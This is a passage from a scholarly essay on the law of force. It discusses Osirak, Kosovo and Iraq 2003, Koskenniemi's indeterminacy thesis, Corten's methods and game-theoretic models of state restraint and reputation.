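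The fifteen governments on the Council all called the violation clear, but they agreed on little else. Their unanimity seems to count against Koskenniemi, since governments with such different interests would hardly have agreed if the arguments on both sides were equally good, but it did not extend to their reasons. The resolution quotes Article 2(4) and never mentions Article 51 or self-defence, so the Council rejected Israel's claim without saying which condition Israel had failed to meet. France's foreign ministry said that any attack on foreign territory violated the law, which leaves no obvious room for self-defence. Uganda thought self-defence required a prior armed attack, while the United States objected that Israel had acted before diplomacy had run its course.

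This disagreement supports Koskenniemi in one respect, because it shows that the members had no common view of when a state may strike first. But it also shows a limit to his thesis, since lawyers who disagree about a rule can still have good legal grounds to agree about a case. Israel's claim failed on the strict reading because no armed attack had occurred, and on the *Caroline* test because the Iraqi weapon was years away. Blum himself spoke of a nuclear capability "by the mid-1980s". The few weeks he stressed were the time left to bomb the reactor safely, because once it was running, a strike would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. Only a very broad version of what D'Alessandra calls the contextual reading of imminence would treat the impending loss of that chance as an imminent attack.

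Politics explains other parts of the outcome better than law does. Iraq and Uganda had demanded mandatory sanctions, but the resolution contains none. Kirkpatrick had made clear that the United States, which had a veto, would approve nothing that harmed Israel's basic interests. She also described days of negotiation over the text. The Americans could have used the same leverage to avoid the words "clear violation", or abstained. But they had other reasons to condemn the raid, such as their diplomacy in Lebanon and their concern about the spread of nuclear weapons, so their vote alone doesn't show that the legal argument persuaded them.

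### Why outcomes are still regular

In the 2005 edition, Koskenniemi distinguished the logical point that lawyers can always make both arguments from the observable fact that "the system still de facto prefers some outcomes" (quoted in Critical Legal Thinking). He has never claimed that the results of legal argument are random, and he calls this preference structural bias. An institution that handles many similar cases develops habits, priorities and a professional consensus that lead it to favour some answers, which he thinks usually protect the existing order.

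In *A política do direito internacional*, a Portuguese translation of an article from 2009, Koskenniemi describes shifting his attention from indeterminacy to these institutional biases, though he still held the earlier thesis. The shift made his work more useful for explaining what happens, because a theory of institutional bias could predict which side will win, which can't be predicted from the fact that both sides can always make an argument.

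An account of this kind is easy to give for Osirak. According to Iraq's foreign minister, 34 other countries had imported 78 research reactors. Their governments had something to lose from a rule that let nervous neighbours bomb such plants. Developing countries wanted nuclear technology, and most governments wanted to protect the inspection system. A body of governments might well have leaned towards condemnation before Blum spoke.

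The explanation is plausible but a little too easy, because after any vote one can describe the majority's view as the institution's bias. To test it, a scholar would have to state the bias in advance and then find cases in which it favoured one side and the better legal argument favoured the other. Osirak doesn't provide that test because the bias and the better argument both favoured Iraq.

Koskenniemi also accepts that some claims persuade better than others. He told Kipp that law is about persuasion, not truth, and that a claim may persuade because it is well argued, because it is familiar, because it protects a valuable interest, because a friend makes it, or because challenging it seems too much trouble. This concedes a good deal, but a judge would admit to being persuaded only by the first of these, the quality of the argument. Competent lawyers know the biases of different institutions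 and take their cases to the ones most likely to agree.

In the same interview, he said that a government that wants territory can claim that its neighbours have carried out an armed attack on some of its people, and then invoke self-defence under Article 51. He said that Russia and Israel have done this. Opponents may find the claim utterly wrong and make their own, but where no institution has the authority to decide, "that is where the law leaves you". He added that every tyrant has an international lawyer to find the exceptions, and that lawyers had themselves been quite happy to argue this way over Kosovo in 1999.

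Koskenniemi nonetheless rejects the common view that international law is dead. Its institutions are in bad shape, he said, but people have seldom invoked its concepts so widely. None of Trump, Putin or Netanyahu has suggested that a state may attack its neighbours at will. Even the American demand for Greenland is a legal claim to sovereign rights, and Denmark opposes it with legal claims. In his view, words such as "aggression" and "self-defence" shape how people see a war, whether or not any court or council acts. He was more dismissive in 1989, when he judged the law useless for justifying or criticising what states do.

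### Are the two arguments equally strong?

The exchange over Osirak shows that each side could always reply, but that does not make their arguments equally strong. Blum was free to reject the *Caroline* test, as he did, but he then had to persuade the Council that a formula many of his listeners treated as settled law no longer applied.

Another weakness of Blum's argument was that it would have allowed Iraq to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona. If a state may destroy an enemy's reactor because the enemy could use it to make a bomb, Iraq had the same right. Israel did not allow international inspection at Dimona, and Iraq's foreign minister cited American intelligence reports that Israel already had nuclear weapons. Blum had said on 12 June that a state cannot claim the benefits of international law without accepting its duties, and Otunnu quoted the remark back to him. Blum could say that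 Iraq had called for Israel's destruction and that Israel had made no such threat. That difference is real, but an exception based on it would still leave each government to judge the other's intentions.

Koskenniemi could answer that equal treatment is itself a standard above states, and that a small country facing destruction may call it utopian. Blum came close to saying so when he stressed how little of a nuclear strike a small state could survive. That would be a reply to the objection, but it would not prove that the two positions are equally strong. To prove that, Koskenniemi would have to compare them in detail, and his general argument about the foundations of law cannot replace that comparison.

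D'Aspremont makes a related objection, although he admires the book and calls its thesis "in many regards, watertight". He thinks the contradiction concerns only the deepest question, which is why international law binds anyone at all. States in a dispute rarely argue about that. They nearly always argue from rules that both have accepted, which they can do without answering the deeper question. Neither Blum nor Otunnu, for example, denied that Article 51 bound Israel. D'Aspremont adds that states do comply with a body of rules, which international bodies partly enforce. He also suspects Koskenniemi of stretching some of the International Court's judgments to fit the theory.

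The Osirak debate supports only part of this. The delegates agreed on the text, but some of the deeper conflict returned when they disagreed about its meaning. Blum wanted to read Article 51 in light of what threatened states would actually do, while Otunnu wanted a limit that held regardless. Still, much of the debate concerned ordinary matters, such as how often inspectors visited and whether diplomatic options had run out. Better evidence could have settled some of those points, whatever anyone believed about the foundations of law.

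D'Aspremont also remarks that most criticisms of the book fall into one of the errors it identifies. He admits that his own appeal to what states actually do will look like apology to Koskenniemi. He presents this as a sign that the thesis is cogent, but it could also count against Koskenniemi, because a theory that classifies every objection in advance may be difficult to refute even if it is wrong.

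The fullest of these replies came from someone who had set out to defend the indeterminacy thesis. In *Indeterminacy of International Law?*, a doctoral study at the University of Zurich, Meier (2021) explains that Koskenniemi's work profoundly shook his views as a student. He repeatedly tried to convince his wife, a practising lawyer, that law was unstable, and was frustrated when she kept insisting on its certainties. He eventually came to agree with her. He also took his main arguments to Helsinki, where Koskenniemi criticised them in person.

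Meier begins with the old joke about a woman who tells an astronomer that the world rests on a giant turtle, which stands on turtles all the way down. In Meier's view, legal meaning no more needs the kind of foundation that Koskenniemi looked for and failed to find than the Earth needs turtles. The daily work and beliefs of lawyers, judges, academics, diplomats and politicians keep legal meaning stable. If all of them treat a case as easy, it is easy, even if there is a contradiction in the theory of consent. Meier therefore thinks that how determinate the law is depends only on legal practice.

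This answers the claim that indeterminacy is everywhere, but it brings Meier closer to Koskenniemi. Both believe that lawyers reach regular answers because of the habits of their profession. Meier thinks those habits give the law its meaning, so a lawyer who ignores them has made a mistake. Koskenniemi sees the habits as a bias and would say the lawyer has made an unpopular choice. He wants people to notice that the profession could have chosen otherwise.

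Meier's approach explains Osirak better. Blum lost on readings of self-defence that lawyers already shared, and it would be odd to say that the law had favoured neither side until the Council voted. The approach helps less where practice is split, as it was over force against an attack that is about to begin. It also offers little protection if practice changes, because Meier would have to say that the law allowed strikes like the one on Osirak if enough governments and lawyers came to accept them.

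## Kosovo, Iraq and the dispute over how to read the rules, 1999 to 2009

If legal practice settles what the law means, as Meier thinks, then the law's meaning depends on whose practice counts. Whose practice counts became an urgent question when the United States and its allies bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 and invaded Iraq in 2003, both times without clear permission from the Security Council. Both wars raised the question Franck had left open, whether a state has broken the ban on force or begun to revise it.

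### Kosovo and "illegal but legitimate"

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, and most of its people were ethnic Albanians. Fighting between Yugoslav forces and Albanian rebels broke out in February 1998 and drove hundreds of thousands of civilians from their homes. On 24 March 1999 NATO, the Western military alliance, began a 78-day bombing campaign against Yugoslavia, which had not attacked a NATO member.

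At the UN Security Council's *3988th Meeting* (1999), held that evening, the Russian ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, argued that NATO's members had put their alliance above the Charter, although Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over all others. He also quoted the 1974 definition of aggression, under which no political, economic or military consideration can justify it. The American representative, Peter Burleigh, answered mostly with facts. He described 40,000 Serb troops in action and nearly a quarter of a million displaced people, and recalled that the Council itself had called the situation a threat to peace. He concluded that NATO's action was "justified and necessary", but never named a legal right to take it. Canada's ambassador also gave humanitarian reasons without citing a legal rule.

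Britain went further and called the bombing legal, as an exceptional measure to prevent an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe. Belgium made the fullest argument when Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice. Its lawyers read Article 2(4) much as Stone and D'Amato had, and concluded that its ban on force did not cover a humanitarian rescue. The Court never ruled on this argument because it found it had no jurisdiction.

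The American silence was unusual because, as Wippman (2001) notes in *Kosovo and the Limits of International Law*, the United States normally gives a specific legal rationale for a large military action. In *Legality Versus Legitimacy*, Chesterman (2002) examined the arguments that governments could have made over Kosovo but did not. He thought governments had overlooked some of these arguments, but that the debate as a whole treated law as one policy justification among others. Governments may also have avoided naming a rule because their rivals could then use it, as Chayes had seen in 1962.

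On 26 March the Council rejected, by twelve votes to three, a Russian draft resolution demanding an end to the bombing. Yugoslavia's representative then complained, according to a United Nations press release (1999), that his country's only choice had been to give up territory or lose it by force. The vote is weak evidence that the Council thought the bombing lawful. Five of the twelve states that voted against the draft were NATO members, and a government could refuse to condemn the campaign without accepting a new right to wage one.

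In 2000 the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, which the Swedish government had set up, called the intervention "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Council had not approved it, and legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the bombing had freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. Commentators used the phrase again in 2026 about the war on Iran.

The Commission's verdict counts against the idea that the law on force supports both sides equally. Its members sympathised with NATO and had every reason to call the bombing lawful if they thought the law allowed it. But they declined to treat illegality as decisive. Wippman thought the breach of the Charter was clear, but he found it unsatisfactory to stop at the word "illegal". In his view, rules that diverge too far from what states do must adapt or lose their relevance. That reasoning favours states with the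 means to depart from the rules. Wippman also could find no clear change in the law, because even NATO's members disagreed about whether such interventions were desirable.

Koskenniemi (2002), in *‘The Lady Doth Protest Too Much’*, examined how his fellow international lawyers responded to the bombing. He observed that most approved of it but also felt that it did not fit a strict reading of the Charter. To reconcile these views, a lawyer might begin with the text, move to the purposes behind it, weigh human rights against sovereignty, and finally appeal to a moral conviction that something had to be done. Koskenniemi doubted that a list of criteria for humanitarian intervention would help, because any list would permit some interventions that its drafters opposed and forbid others that they wanted.

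He called this movement a turn to ethics and distrusted it. He argued that powerful states decide which emergencies lead to intervention, and that lawyers absorbed in emergencies pay less attention to poverty and other routine suffering. He therefore saw some value in formal law, which weak states can at least invoke against strong ones. This is hard to reconcile with his harsher verdict of 1989, because if the formal rule could support either side as easily as a moral conviction could, lawyers would have lost little by abandoning it.

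### The American doctrine and the case for invading Iraq

In September 2002 President George W. Bush's administration published a National Security Strategy that proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to new enemies. Lawyers had traditionally looked for visible preparations, such as an army massing at a border. Bush's officials argued that terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction could strike without such warning, so the United States might have to act first even if it did not know when or where an attack would come. The strategy used the word "pre-emption", which usually means using force against an imminent attack, but much of what it described was preventive force.

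Iraq seemed to be the case for which the administration had written the doctrine. Yet when the United States and Britain explained the invasion to the Security Council in March 2003, they relied mainly on the Council's own resolutions. Their argument ran as follows:

1. In November 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Resolution 678 authorized states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace and security to the area.
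2. In April 1991, Resolution 687 set the terms of a ceasefire, which required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The allies said that this had suspended the authority to use force without ending it.
3. In November 2002, Resolution 1441 found Iraq in "material breach" of those terms and gave it a final opportunity to comply. The allies said that Iraq had failed to do so and that the authority of 1990 had therefore revived.

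Kleimann (2006), in *Positivism, the New Haven School, and the Use of Force*, rejects the second step because he reads Resolution 687 as ending the authorization. He adds that Resolution 1441 did not expressly permit force. The United States and Britain drafted a further resolution that would have, but never put it to a vote because France, Russia and China opposed it. The harder question is who may decide that a breach revives the authorization. The Council set the ceasefire terms, so presumably it must also decide what follows when Iraq breaks them.

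The allies did have an arguable precedent. In 1991 the Security Council condemned Iraq's repression of its Kurdish population in Resolution 688 without authorizing force, and Western governments cited the resolution when they closed parts of Iraq's airspace. Kleimann treats that episode as another doubtful reading of a resolution, but a lawyer who thought past practice could broaden the meaning of the Council's words might see it as support.

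The British government had reason to avoid the doctrine of 2002, because its Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, advised Prime Minister Tony Blair on 7 March 2003 that international law did not recognise a right to use force against a danger that was not imminent. He thought there was a reasonable case for reviving the authority to use force in Resolution 678, though a new resolution would be safer. The American government disagreed with him about the doctrine and added a reference to defending the United States in its letter to the Security Council. But an argument based on the resolutions suited its allies better and, like Chayes's argument over Cuba, was harder for other states to copy. Resolution 678 concerned only Iraq, while India and Pakistan could each have invoked a general right of prevention against the other.

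The United States had announced a broad claim in a policy document but relied mainly on a narrower one when other governments would judge its case. Legal opinion evidently influenced which argument the allies used, but it did not stop the invasion. Most international lawyers outside the two governments rejected the narrower argument too.

### Kennedy on law as a shared vocabulary

David Kennedy, whose early work had inspired Koskenniemi, was more interested in what happens when everyone makes such arguments than in whether they were right. In *Of War and Law* (2006), he described law as a vocabulary that soldiers, officials and their critics now share. Military lawyers review targets before pilots bomb them. Governments defend a strike as necessary and proportionate, and human rights groups use the same terms to condemn it.

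Kennedy connected this with a change in the law. Nineteenth-century lawyers liked sharp divisions, such as between war and peace or soldier and civilian. Their successors more often use standards that require people to weigh one consideration against another. Commanders can fit these standards to the circumstances, and critics can use them to object to almost any attack. The people who plan wars will listen to such critics, but this way of arguing also helps make legality the main test of whether a killing was acceptable.

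Kennedy worried most that all sides could believe they were right while nobody felt responsible for the killing. Suppose a commander expects that bombing an enemy headquarters will kill ten civilians next door, and a lawyer advises that this is not excessive in relation to the military gain. The commander can then feel that the law permitted the strike, while the lawyer feels that the commander chose it. A critic who cannot show that the ten deaths were excessive has little left to say about them. Kennedy wanted soldiers and lawyers to recognise these decisions as their own.

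Although this example concerns how armies fight, the argument also fits the decision to start a war. In early 2003 much public debate was about whether the allies needed a second resolution, as if Security Council approval would have made the invasion wise. But Kennedy was interpreting debates and professional habits and did not measure how responsible anyone felt, and at least one official's experience counts against his argument. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, deputy legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, resigned in March 2003 because she believed the invasion was unlawful without a new resolution. The law seems to have made her feel more responsible for the war, though her colleagues who shared her doubts stayed in their jobs.

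### Corten's two methods

The Belgian lawyer Olivier Corten explained the disagreement more technically in a 2005 article, arguing that lawyers who reach opposite conclusions about force have often used two different methods to find the law. His *Methodological Choices and Debates Concerning the Non-Use of Force* (2020) sets out both methods again with later examples.

Under what Corten calls the *extensive* method, custom is the main source of law, consists chiefly of what states do, and can change fast. The American lawyer Michael Scharf, one of Corten's examples, gives a leading role to "custom pioneers" such as the United States. Under the *restrictive* method, the Charter's text counts for at least as much as custom, all states count equally, and conduct matters only if it expresses a belief about what the law permits. The rule changes when states as a whole accept a new justification.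 The two methods are ideal types, and Corten says most lawyers fall somewhere between them.

Suppose a government wants to destroy a neighbour's weapons programme that may threaten it in three years. A lawyer using the extensive method begins with the word "inherent" in Article 51 and the older right it preserves. She asks what self-defence is for and whether waiting would be reasonable. Daniel Bethlehem, a former British legal adviser whom Corten quotes, wrote that self-defence must be "reasonable and appropriate to the threats and circumstances of the day". The lawyer then looks for precedents, such as Israel's raid on Osirak and the American strategy of 2002. If she gives little weight to the states that objected, she can conclude the strike is lawful.

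But the method does not require her to reach that conclusion. The United States voted to condemn the raid on Osirak, and in 2003 it preferred to rely on Security Council resolutions. Even a lawyer who gives American practice more weight than any other state's has little evidence that Washington treated preventive force as settled law. Bethlehem himself wrote about an "imminent or actual" attack, which would exclude a danger three years away.

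A lawyer using the restrictive method begins with the words "if an armed attack occurs". She notices that the drafters mentioned threats in Articles 2(4) and 39 but not in Article 51, though they could have done so. To overcome that reading, she would need clear legal claims by the states that used preventive force and acceptance by the others, not just their silence. Instead, she finds that the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states, declared in 2018 that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". She concludes that the strike is unlawful.

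Her answer is firmer because, under the restrictive method, if states are divided, the original meaning stands until they agree to change it. Such agreement is difficult but possible. For example, states have long accepted that a permanent member's abstention is not a veto, although the wording of Article 27 suggests otherwise. They have also accepted that the Council may authorize governments to use their own armies, although the Charter provides only for forces under UN command.

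The two methods also lead to different readings of the wars. On the restrictive method, the allies' reliance on Council resolutions in 2003 strengthened the ban, because even governments breaking it justified the invasion within its terms. On the extensive method, the invasion itself matters more than how the allies justified it. The verdict "illegal but legitimate" makes sense only on the restrictive side, where legality and legitimacy are separate questions. Lawyers on the extensive side tend to merge them, so they treat a good enough reason for bombing Yugoslavia as a reason to think it lawful. Corten notes that Britain and the few others who claimed a right of humanitarian intervention won little support. In 2005 the UN General Assembly endorsed collective action to protect populations from atrocities, but only through the Security Council.

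Some lawyers have tried to avoid the strict test for changing a rule. Raphaël van Steenberghe argued that a state needs less evidence to *interpret* the Charter through later practice than to *modify* it. Corten replies that nobody can reliably separate the two, because every interpretation changes a rule a little, and a government that wants a new rule will always say it is interpreting the old one.

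### The New Haven School

The New Haven School, the policy-oriented approach that McDougal and the political scientist Harold Lasswell developed at Yale, goes further than the extensive method. They regarded law as a continuing process of decisions by people with authority and power, and they wanted lawyers to judge those decisions by their effect on goals such as human dignity. A lawyer who follows them can ask directly which outcome would best serve a decent world order, without having to prove that custom has changed.

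Kleimann calls the school isolated among scholars but unusually powerful. Rosalyn Higgins, a former student of McDougal's, became president of the International Court of Justice in 2006. Kleimann also cites Abraham Sofaer, a former Legal Adviser to the State Department, who claimed that every Legal Adviser on record had accepted the view that most scholars reject. If Sofaer meant a broad right of self-defence, his claim is too sweeping, because Chayes was Legal Adviser in 1962 and refused to rely on such a right.

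Kleimann thinks neither the New Haven School nor positivism, which looks for law in treaties and established custom, is the more accurate description of law. He prefers positivism because law must stay separate from politics to restrain anyone, and he thinks the New Haven School makes force too easy to justify. The debate over Vietnam partly supports his view. Richard Falk and John Norton Moore both drew on McDougal's approach, but Falk concluded that the American war was illegal while Moore defended it. People who agree that law should serve human dignity can still disagree about which side is serving it. Positivism also leaves some doubt about what the law is. Kleimann accepts that Israel's rescue of hostages at Entebbe in Uganda in 1976 may have helped to widen the right of self-defence, even though the Soviet Union and many developing countries opposed a right to intervene.

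### Whether the choice of method is free

Corten concedes that nobody can prove one method superior. The choice is philosophical or political, and he says openly that he is a restrictivist. Citing the International Court's judgments, which mostly follow the restrictive method, persuades only people who already think the Court's view should prevail. Andrea Bianchi wrote in 2009 that practitioners always presuppose a method, even if they are unaware of it.

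A scholar must still choose a method, so Corten has moved the indeterminacy rather than removed it. Koskenniemi could say that lawyers now choose between two methods instead of two answers. But the change matters in practice because a method applies to many cases, including those in which it gives an inconvenient result. A government that gives heavy weight to state practice to justify its own bombing will have trouble insisting on the text when a rival does the same.

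Russia's position on Kosovo counted against it when it used force in Georgia. During the Kosovo debate, Lavrov had warned the Security Council that the "virus of illegal unilateral approaches" could spread. He was foreign minister when Russian troops entered Georgia in August 2008, after Georgian forces attacked the breakaway region of South Ossetia. Russia claimed self-defence and said it was also protecting civilians. In September 2009, a fact-finding mission commissioned by the European Union accepted that Russia could defend its peacekeepers in South Ossetia but found that the advance deep into Georgia went well beyond that. The mission also found that Russia could not rely on humanitarian intervention, because Russia had consistently rejected that justification over Kosovo. By then Russia had recognised South Ossetia as an independent state, and its troops remained there.

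## Rational-choice scepticism and its critics

Russia's decision to keep its troops in South Ossetia fits the theory of two American law professors, Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), they argued that states comply with international law only when it serves their interests. They had already made this argument about unwritten law in *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), where they rejected the usual view that states follow custom from a sense of moral or legal obligation.

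Goldsmith and Posner use rational choice, a method from economics. The analyst lists what a state wants, assumes it will choose whatever gets it the most of that, given what other states are likely to do, and checks whether this accounts for its behaviour. They deliberately left out a preference for obeying international law for its own sake, because they thought that explaining obedience by a taste for obedience would explain nothing.

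Goldsmith and Posner's theory does not depend on the law being vague. Koskenniemi doubted that legal argument could single out one answer. Goldsmith and Posner can accept that it often does and still hold that a government will ignore the answer if it would rather act otherwise. Their claim is about why states act and what difference the law makes. Clear rules even have a use in their theory, because two states that want to stop attacking each other must agree on what counts as an attack. States would find such bargains harder to keep if every rule supported both sides equally well.

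### Four patterns of behaviour

Goldsmith and Posner sort the behaviour that lawyers describe as compliance into four patterns:

- Coincidence of interest: each state does what it would have done anyway. In 1900 the US Supreme Court held that custom protected coastal fishing boats in wartime, after the American navy had seized two off Cuba. Goldsmith and Posner thought that navies usually spared such boats because a cargo of fish was not worth a warship's time.
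- Coercion: one state forces another to act against its wishes. In November 1861 an American warship stopped the British steamer *Trent* and took off two envoys of the rebel Confederacy. Britain demanded their release and sent troops to Canada. President Lincoln's government, which could not afford a second war, let them go. A lawyer might record this as respect for neutral shipping, but the British threat explains it just as well.
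- Coordination: both states want a common rule and care less about which rule it is. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on signals and manoeuvres for warships that were shadowing each other. Neither navy wanted a collision that might start a fight, so neither gained by ignoring the signals.
- Cooperation: each state would gain by breaking the rule once, but holds back because the other would retaliate. Britain and Germany both had stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, and neither used it in battle against the other.

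The history of gas warfare also offers a rough test of Goldsmith and Posner's theory. Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of gas in war, before Italy invaded in October 1935. Italy used mustard gas, and Ethiopia had no gas with which to reply. The rule was as clear as it was for Britain and Germany a few years later, but those two countries could each have retaliated in kind. The contrast is what Goldsmith and Posner would expect, though two wars that differed in many other ways cannot prove their theory.

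Henkin had credited the ban on force with preventing wars. The sceptics reply that most pairs of states have no reason to fight each other, so their peace is a coincidence of interest. But the sceptics cannot observe motives any better than Henkin could. Peace along a border might fit any of the four patterns, and an analyst who chooses the pattern afterwards can always find one that explains the peace without the law.

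### Why governments give legal reasons

Governments talk about international law a great deal, which is odd if it does not influence what they do. Posner and Goldsmith (2000), in *Moral and Legal Rhetoric in International Relations*, explain this with models of signalling and *cheap talk*, statements that take almost no effort to make and do not bind the speaker.

They give two reasons why governments make legal arguments for war. One is to deflect suspicion. Suppose that some governments have limited aims and others plan further conquests. A government with limited aims gives a legal reason for its war to look harmless. The ambitious ones copy it, because staying silent would reveal their plans. Soon every government offers legal reasons and nobody learns much from them, but any government that stopped would look suspicious. Candour hurt Germany in August 1914, when its chancellor told parliament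 that the invasion of Belgium broke international law and that necessity knew no law. Germany's enemies quoted the admission against it throughout the war.

The other reason states use legal language is to coordinate. When two states both gain from a common understanding, words alone can help them reach it, because neither has a motive to lie. The language of promises and breaches suits this purpose, since people already use it to make bargains and complain when someone breaks one. On this account, governments talk about law for strategic reasons, not because they wish to obey it.

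Koskenniemi observed that even leaders who wage contested wars do not claim a right to attack their neighbours at will. Posner and Goldsmith would explain this as cheap talk, and would expect leaders who cared nothing for the law to avoid the claim too.

The Cuban missile crisis is harder for Posner and Goldsmith to explain. If legal claims had no consequences, the United States should have used every claim it had, but Chayes refused to rely on Article 51 because other states could have copied the argument. He evidently thought that a claim made in 1962 could harm the United States later. Posner and Goldsmith might answer that his argument changed what other governments expected the United States to tolerate. But legal talk would then affect conduct more than the phrase "cheap talk" suggests.

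### When retaliation is enough

The pattern of cooperation shows most clearly how states could restrain themselves without caring about law. Suppose two neighbours choose in each round between holding back and striking. The numbers stand for how much each state values the result:

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A strikes** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

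If they meet only once, A does better by striking, whatever B does. A gets 5 rather than 3 if B holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if B strikes. B reasons the same way, so both strike and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Repeating the game does not produce restraint if both states know when it will end. In the last round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both strike. Since both will strike in the last round whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

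Restraint becomes possible when neither knows which round will be the last. Suppose each state follows a *grim trigger*, which means that it holds back until the other strikes and then strikes in every later round. Let *w* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. A patient state has a high *w*. Its two options are worth:

- Holding back: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)
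- Striking now: 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

Holding back is at least as good as striking when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A state with *w* = 0.9 values peace at 30 and a strike at 14, so it holds back.

Law plays no part in the calculation, so two governments that had never heard of the UN Charter could reach the same result, provided they could recognise a strike. Goldsmith and Posner therefore see no need to invoke law to explain why two rivals refrain from attacking each other.

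### When a state may not survive

Now suppose that the patient state expects, in every round, only a 50 per cent chance of still being an independent player in the next, perhaps because it fears conquest or a rival's superintelligence. This halves the weight it gives the next round, from 0.9 to 0.45, which is below the threshold. Holding back is now worth about 5.5 and striking about 5.8, so restraint fails even though the state's patience and the rules have not changed.

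This result assumes that the rival is following the grim trigger and would have held back, and that a state that loses its independence gets nothing afterwards. It also assumes that the danger comes back in every round and that a strike does not change it.

The case for striking depends heavily on the danger recurring. If the state faced a single crisis with a 50 per cent chance of survival and expected to be safe afterwards, holding back would be worth 16.5 and striking 9.5. The chance of surviving the crisis would have to fall below about 11 per cent before striking became the better choice. A government that strikes because of a single crisis must therefore think its position almost hopeless or expect the strike to improve it.

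The last assumption is the least realistic, because a preventive strike is meant to improve the chance of survival. If a strike raised that chance from 50 to 90 per cent a round, it would be worth about 9.3, far more than the 5.5 from holding back. If it started a wider war and cut the chance to 20 per cent, it would be worth about 5.2, and the state would do better to wait. Striking and waiting are worth the same if a strike leaves the chance at about 35 per cent.

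The more effective a government expects a strike to be, the less danger it will tolerate before striking. If it expects the strike to change nothing, the danger must exceed about 44 per cent a round before striking is the better choice, but 13 per cent is enough if it expects the strike to remove the danger completely. A general's optimism about a strike can therefore do more to bring about a war than a lawyer's permissive reading of the law, and that optimism can be mistaken. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that Israel's raid on Osirak had led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme.

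A threat of retaliation that normally works may fail against a government that expects to lose everything. This gives a firmer basis to Acheson's claim that law does not deal with the survival of states. But explaining why such a government might strike does not establish whether it would be entitled to.

### Guzman on reputation

The American law professor Andrew Guzman uses the same method but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In *The Promise of International Law*, Guzman (2006) notes that Goldsmith and Posner can be read as making only the modest claim that international law emerges from states pursuing their interests. He has little objection to that claim, because law may be one influence on what a state's interests are. But he disputes their further claims that custom exerts no outside influence on states and that treaties probably cannot solve problems that require many states to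 act together. He sees no theoretical reason to conclude that the law is ineffective in either case.

In Guzman's own theory, three consequences deter states from breaking a rule. Reciprocity means that the other side stops observing the rule too, as when an army that comes under fire during a truce starts shooting again. Retaliation goes further, because the injured state accepts a loss of its own to punish the offender, for example by cutting off trade. The third consequence is damage to reputation, the subject of *Reputation and International Law*, a further reply to the two sceptics. Other states demand more safeguards before dealing again with a state that has broken its commitments, or refuse to deal with it at all.

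Reputation gives the law a role that it lacks in the repeated game. A bombing raid shows other states that the attacker will use force when it wants to. If the attacker had promised not to, the raid also shows that its promises are unreliable, which gives other states reason to be wary of it on other matters. A rational government should therefore consider how breaking the rule would damage its reputation when deciding whether to carry out the raid.

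In the example, the endangered state preferred striking to holding back by only about 0.36, so a loss of reputation worth more than that would have prevented the strike. But if the strike raised its chance of survival to 90 per cent, the advantage of striking would be about 3.8, more than the value of a whole round of peace. Concern for reputation can therefore change a close decision, but it is unlikely to stop a government that sees a strike as its best hope of survival. Such a government also has less reason to value its reputation, since it may not last long enough to benefit from it.

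Goldsmith and Posner also object that a state may have several reputations. A government that bombs its neighbour may still pay its debts, and other governments know this. After Israel's raid on Osirak, the United States held up a delivery of fighter aircraft to Israel but released them within months, and the two countries signed a free-trade agreement in 1985. A state may also want a reputation for being dangerous to provoke, which an illegal raid can help it build.

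Even when a state loses some cooperation by carrying out a raid, the law may not be the reason. In April 1986 France and Spain refused to let American bombers cross their territory to attack Libya, so the aircraft had to take a longer route. But both governments also feared terrorist reprisals and disagreed with American policy, so they might have refused even if they had thought the raid lawful.

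Guzman had already conceded much of this in a 2002 article, arguing that the law has least influence where the stakes are highest, as in war and arms control. He thought scholars who focused on those subjects underestimated international law as a whole. That is a fair defence of the rules on trade or fishing, but his view of the ban on force is closer to Goldsmith and Posner's than the titles of their works suggest.

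### Norman and Trachtman on custom among many states

The ban on force covers nearly two hundred states. Goldsmith and Posner thought the logic of repeated games might explain restraint between two states, but that explaining it among many usually required unrealistic assumptions. The economist Mancur Olson had argued in 1965 that large groups of self-interested people rarely act for their common good unless someone forces them to.

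The economist George Norman and the lawyer Joel Trachtman answered Goldsmith and Posner with their own model in *The Customary International Law Game* (2005). They first accuse the pair of posing a false choice between self-interest and law. If all behaviour is assumed to be self-interested, and "law" is defined as whatever lies outside self-interest, then law cannot affect behaviour. Norman and Trachtman reply that a rule can work through self-interest by changing what a state gains from each option. States make the rule collectively, but each state must take the existing rule into account.

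Norman and Trachtman then treat the many-state game as a set of two-state games. If A breaks the rule against B, only B retaliates, and only against A. They chose this arrangement partly because it makes restraint harder to sustain. If third states also retaliated, A would have more to lose, so any state patient enough to comply when it fears only its victim would also comply when it fears the others. In this model, a large number of states does not by itself prevent cooperation. They add that the number of states that matter is often small, quoting Schachter's remark that three or four naval powers made most of the law of the sea.

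Deterrence depends largely on how the victim would retaliate. Under the grim trigger, the victim threatens to respond to a single attack by fighting for ever, but states may not carry out this threat. Once A has struck B, both sides would be better off returning to peace, and A can propose that they do. If A expects B to agree, the threat will not deter A.

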